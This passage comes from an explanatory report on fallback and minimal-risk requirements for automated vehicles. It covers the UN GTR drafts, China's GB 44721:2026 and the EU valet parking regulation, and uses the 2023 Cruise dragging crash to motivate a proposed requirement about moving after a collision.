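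The rules distinguish features that need a fallback user (ADSF-1) from those that do not (ADSF-2). According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, an ADSF-1 feature must check that the user is ready before transferring control. If no user is available or the user does not respond, the vehicle must bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. An early draft of the official guidance suggested that ADSF-2 features could meet a lower standard. SAE proposed a correction, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), that would require both kinds to aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules after an ODD exit.

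Under another guidance proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities" means any failure in the system's ability to drive within its ODD, including faults that produce no warning signal but that a human driver would notice. A worn lens would therefore count as soon as it impaired driving, even though no circuit had failed, which would close the gap the two ISO standards leave between electronic faults and wear. An amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) requires the manufacturer to describe how the feature responds to failures, for example through a fallback, redundant or diverse systems, or the removal of functions.

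The evidence required is less definite. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, which sells testing software, quotes a requirement for "reasonable coverage of the ODD and its boundaries", including scenarios in which the system has to start a fallback. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the European Commission's proposed guidance on how much fallback testing is "sufficient" encourages manufacturers to justify their choice and number of scenarios, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for choosing the sample size. A manufacturer could therefore argue for 30 tests or 3,000, and the approval authority would have no common standard for judging the argument.

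The requirements for when there is too little time for a handover are also unsettled. The proposals from Canada and its partners, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to September 2026, would require an ADSF-1 feature to bring the car to a mitigated risk condition if there is not enough time for a transition, or if the user is not suitably engaged when that time runs out. Their sponsors want to avoid handing control to someone who is unprepared. The proposals would make the budget calculation above binding for a car entering fog, which could not rely on the driver if it had less than ten seconds, or whatever time the manufacturer can justify, for the transition.

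Canada also wants the rules to name possible stopping places, such as in lane, on the shoulder or in a parking space, and to require the system to choose among them. The group responsible for the rules has put off deciding how to treat a collision that the chosen stopping place contributed to. Its second phase of work starts in The Hague on 7 December 2026, with draft changes due by January 2029.

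### China's standard and the EU's parking rules

China's mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, is more specific about where to stop. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN working party that the national rules build on the GTR draft and add more detailed provisions. China published the standard on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later.

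According to GlobalAutoRegs's summary, a Level 3 system, which relies on a fallback user, must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if that user fails to take over. It should aim to stop safely at the roadside without obstructing traffic, or at least within its lane if a severe failure makes that unsafe. The user may intervene at any time, and the system can be switched on again only after the vehicle is restarted. A Level 4 system, which needs no fallback user, must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on the severity of the failure.

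The standard also requires a Level 3 system to be capable of changing lanes during the manoeuvre. The perception component therefore needs working side and rear coverage after a failure, as in FR3, unless the failure is severe enough to justify stopping in lane. A car with a single rear sensor would have to treat the loss of that sensor as severe.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers a much easier case, automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and returns to its user. The Commission adopted it to lift the limit of 1,500 vehicles of each type per year for this use. The speed limit is 30 km/h, at which Ego would need 19 metres to stop. The car must go directly to a minimal risk condition if it detects misuse or damage to itself, and it may leave that condition if a driver takes manual control.

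The rules also cover a car that "only appears to leave the ODD", for example because of a temporary error in its estimated position. If the system confirms that the car is still inside, the event does not justify a minimal risk condition, and the trip may continue immediately. This sensibly avoids needless stops, but the rule sets no time limit for the confirmation and does not specify what the car should do in the meantime. At 30 km/h, a car that kept going for three seconds would cover 25 metres, possibly onto a public road.

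A specification could fill this gap by requiring the car to slow to walking pace at the first sign of an ODD exit and to stop if the system cannot confirm the car's position within two seconds. The confirmation should come from a different source, such as a marker on the wall, because the same faulty position estimate could wrongly place the car back inside the ODD.

The rule makes most sense for position errors, which other evidence can quickly correct. Extending it to fog would be risky because a single clear reading may only indicate a gap between two fog banks.

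### When the fallback is the hazard

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but still hit the pedestrian, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with the person trapped underneath, dragging them about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. According to their findings, published in January 2024, the system had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and lost track of the pedestrian. The system was programmed to pull over after a minor collision to clear the road. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software that chose this response.

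The first stop had already brought the car to rest, so the later injuries came from the attempt to reach a better place. FR1 to FR3 would not necessarily have prevented them. FR1 ends when the car is stationary, and the space at the roadside may well have been free. The missing requirement concerns the area that ordinary driving sensors cover worst:

- FR4, moving after contact: After any collision or suspected collision, the component shall report the area under and immediately around Ego as clear only if sensors that cover that area confirm it. Otherwise it shall report the area as unknown, and Ego shall remain stationary.

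The word "suspected" is there because the Cruise system registered a collision but misjudged its type. A requirement that applied only to recognised collisions with pedestrians would have failed in the same way. Few cars have sensors underneath, so FR4 will usually keep the car where it is until a person has checked.

The draft GTR took a similar approach. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation quotes it as requiring a vehicle to remain "stationary unless directed by a road safety agent" after a collision, and objects that help may be far away in some parts of the United States. On a fast road at night, a stationary car can cause a second crash, as in the fog example above. A remote operator with a view of the car's surroundings could shorten the wait, but would need to see under the car before allowing it to move. If nobody can see under it, hazard lights and an immediate call to the emergency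 services reduce the danger of a crash from behind without risking the person who may be underneath.
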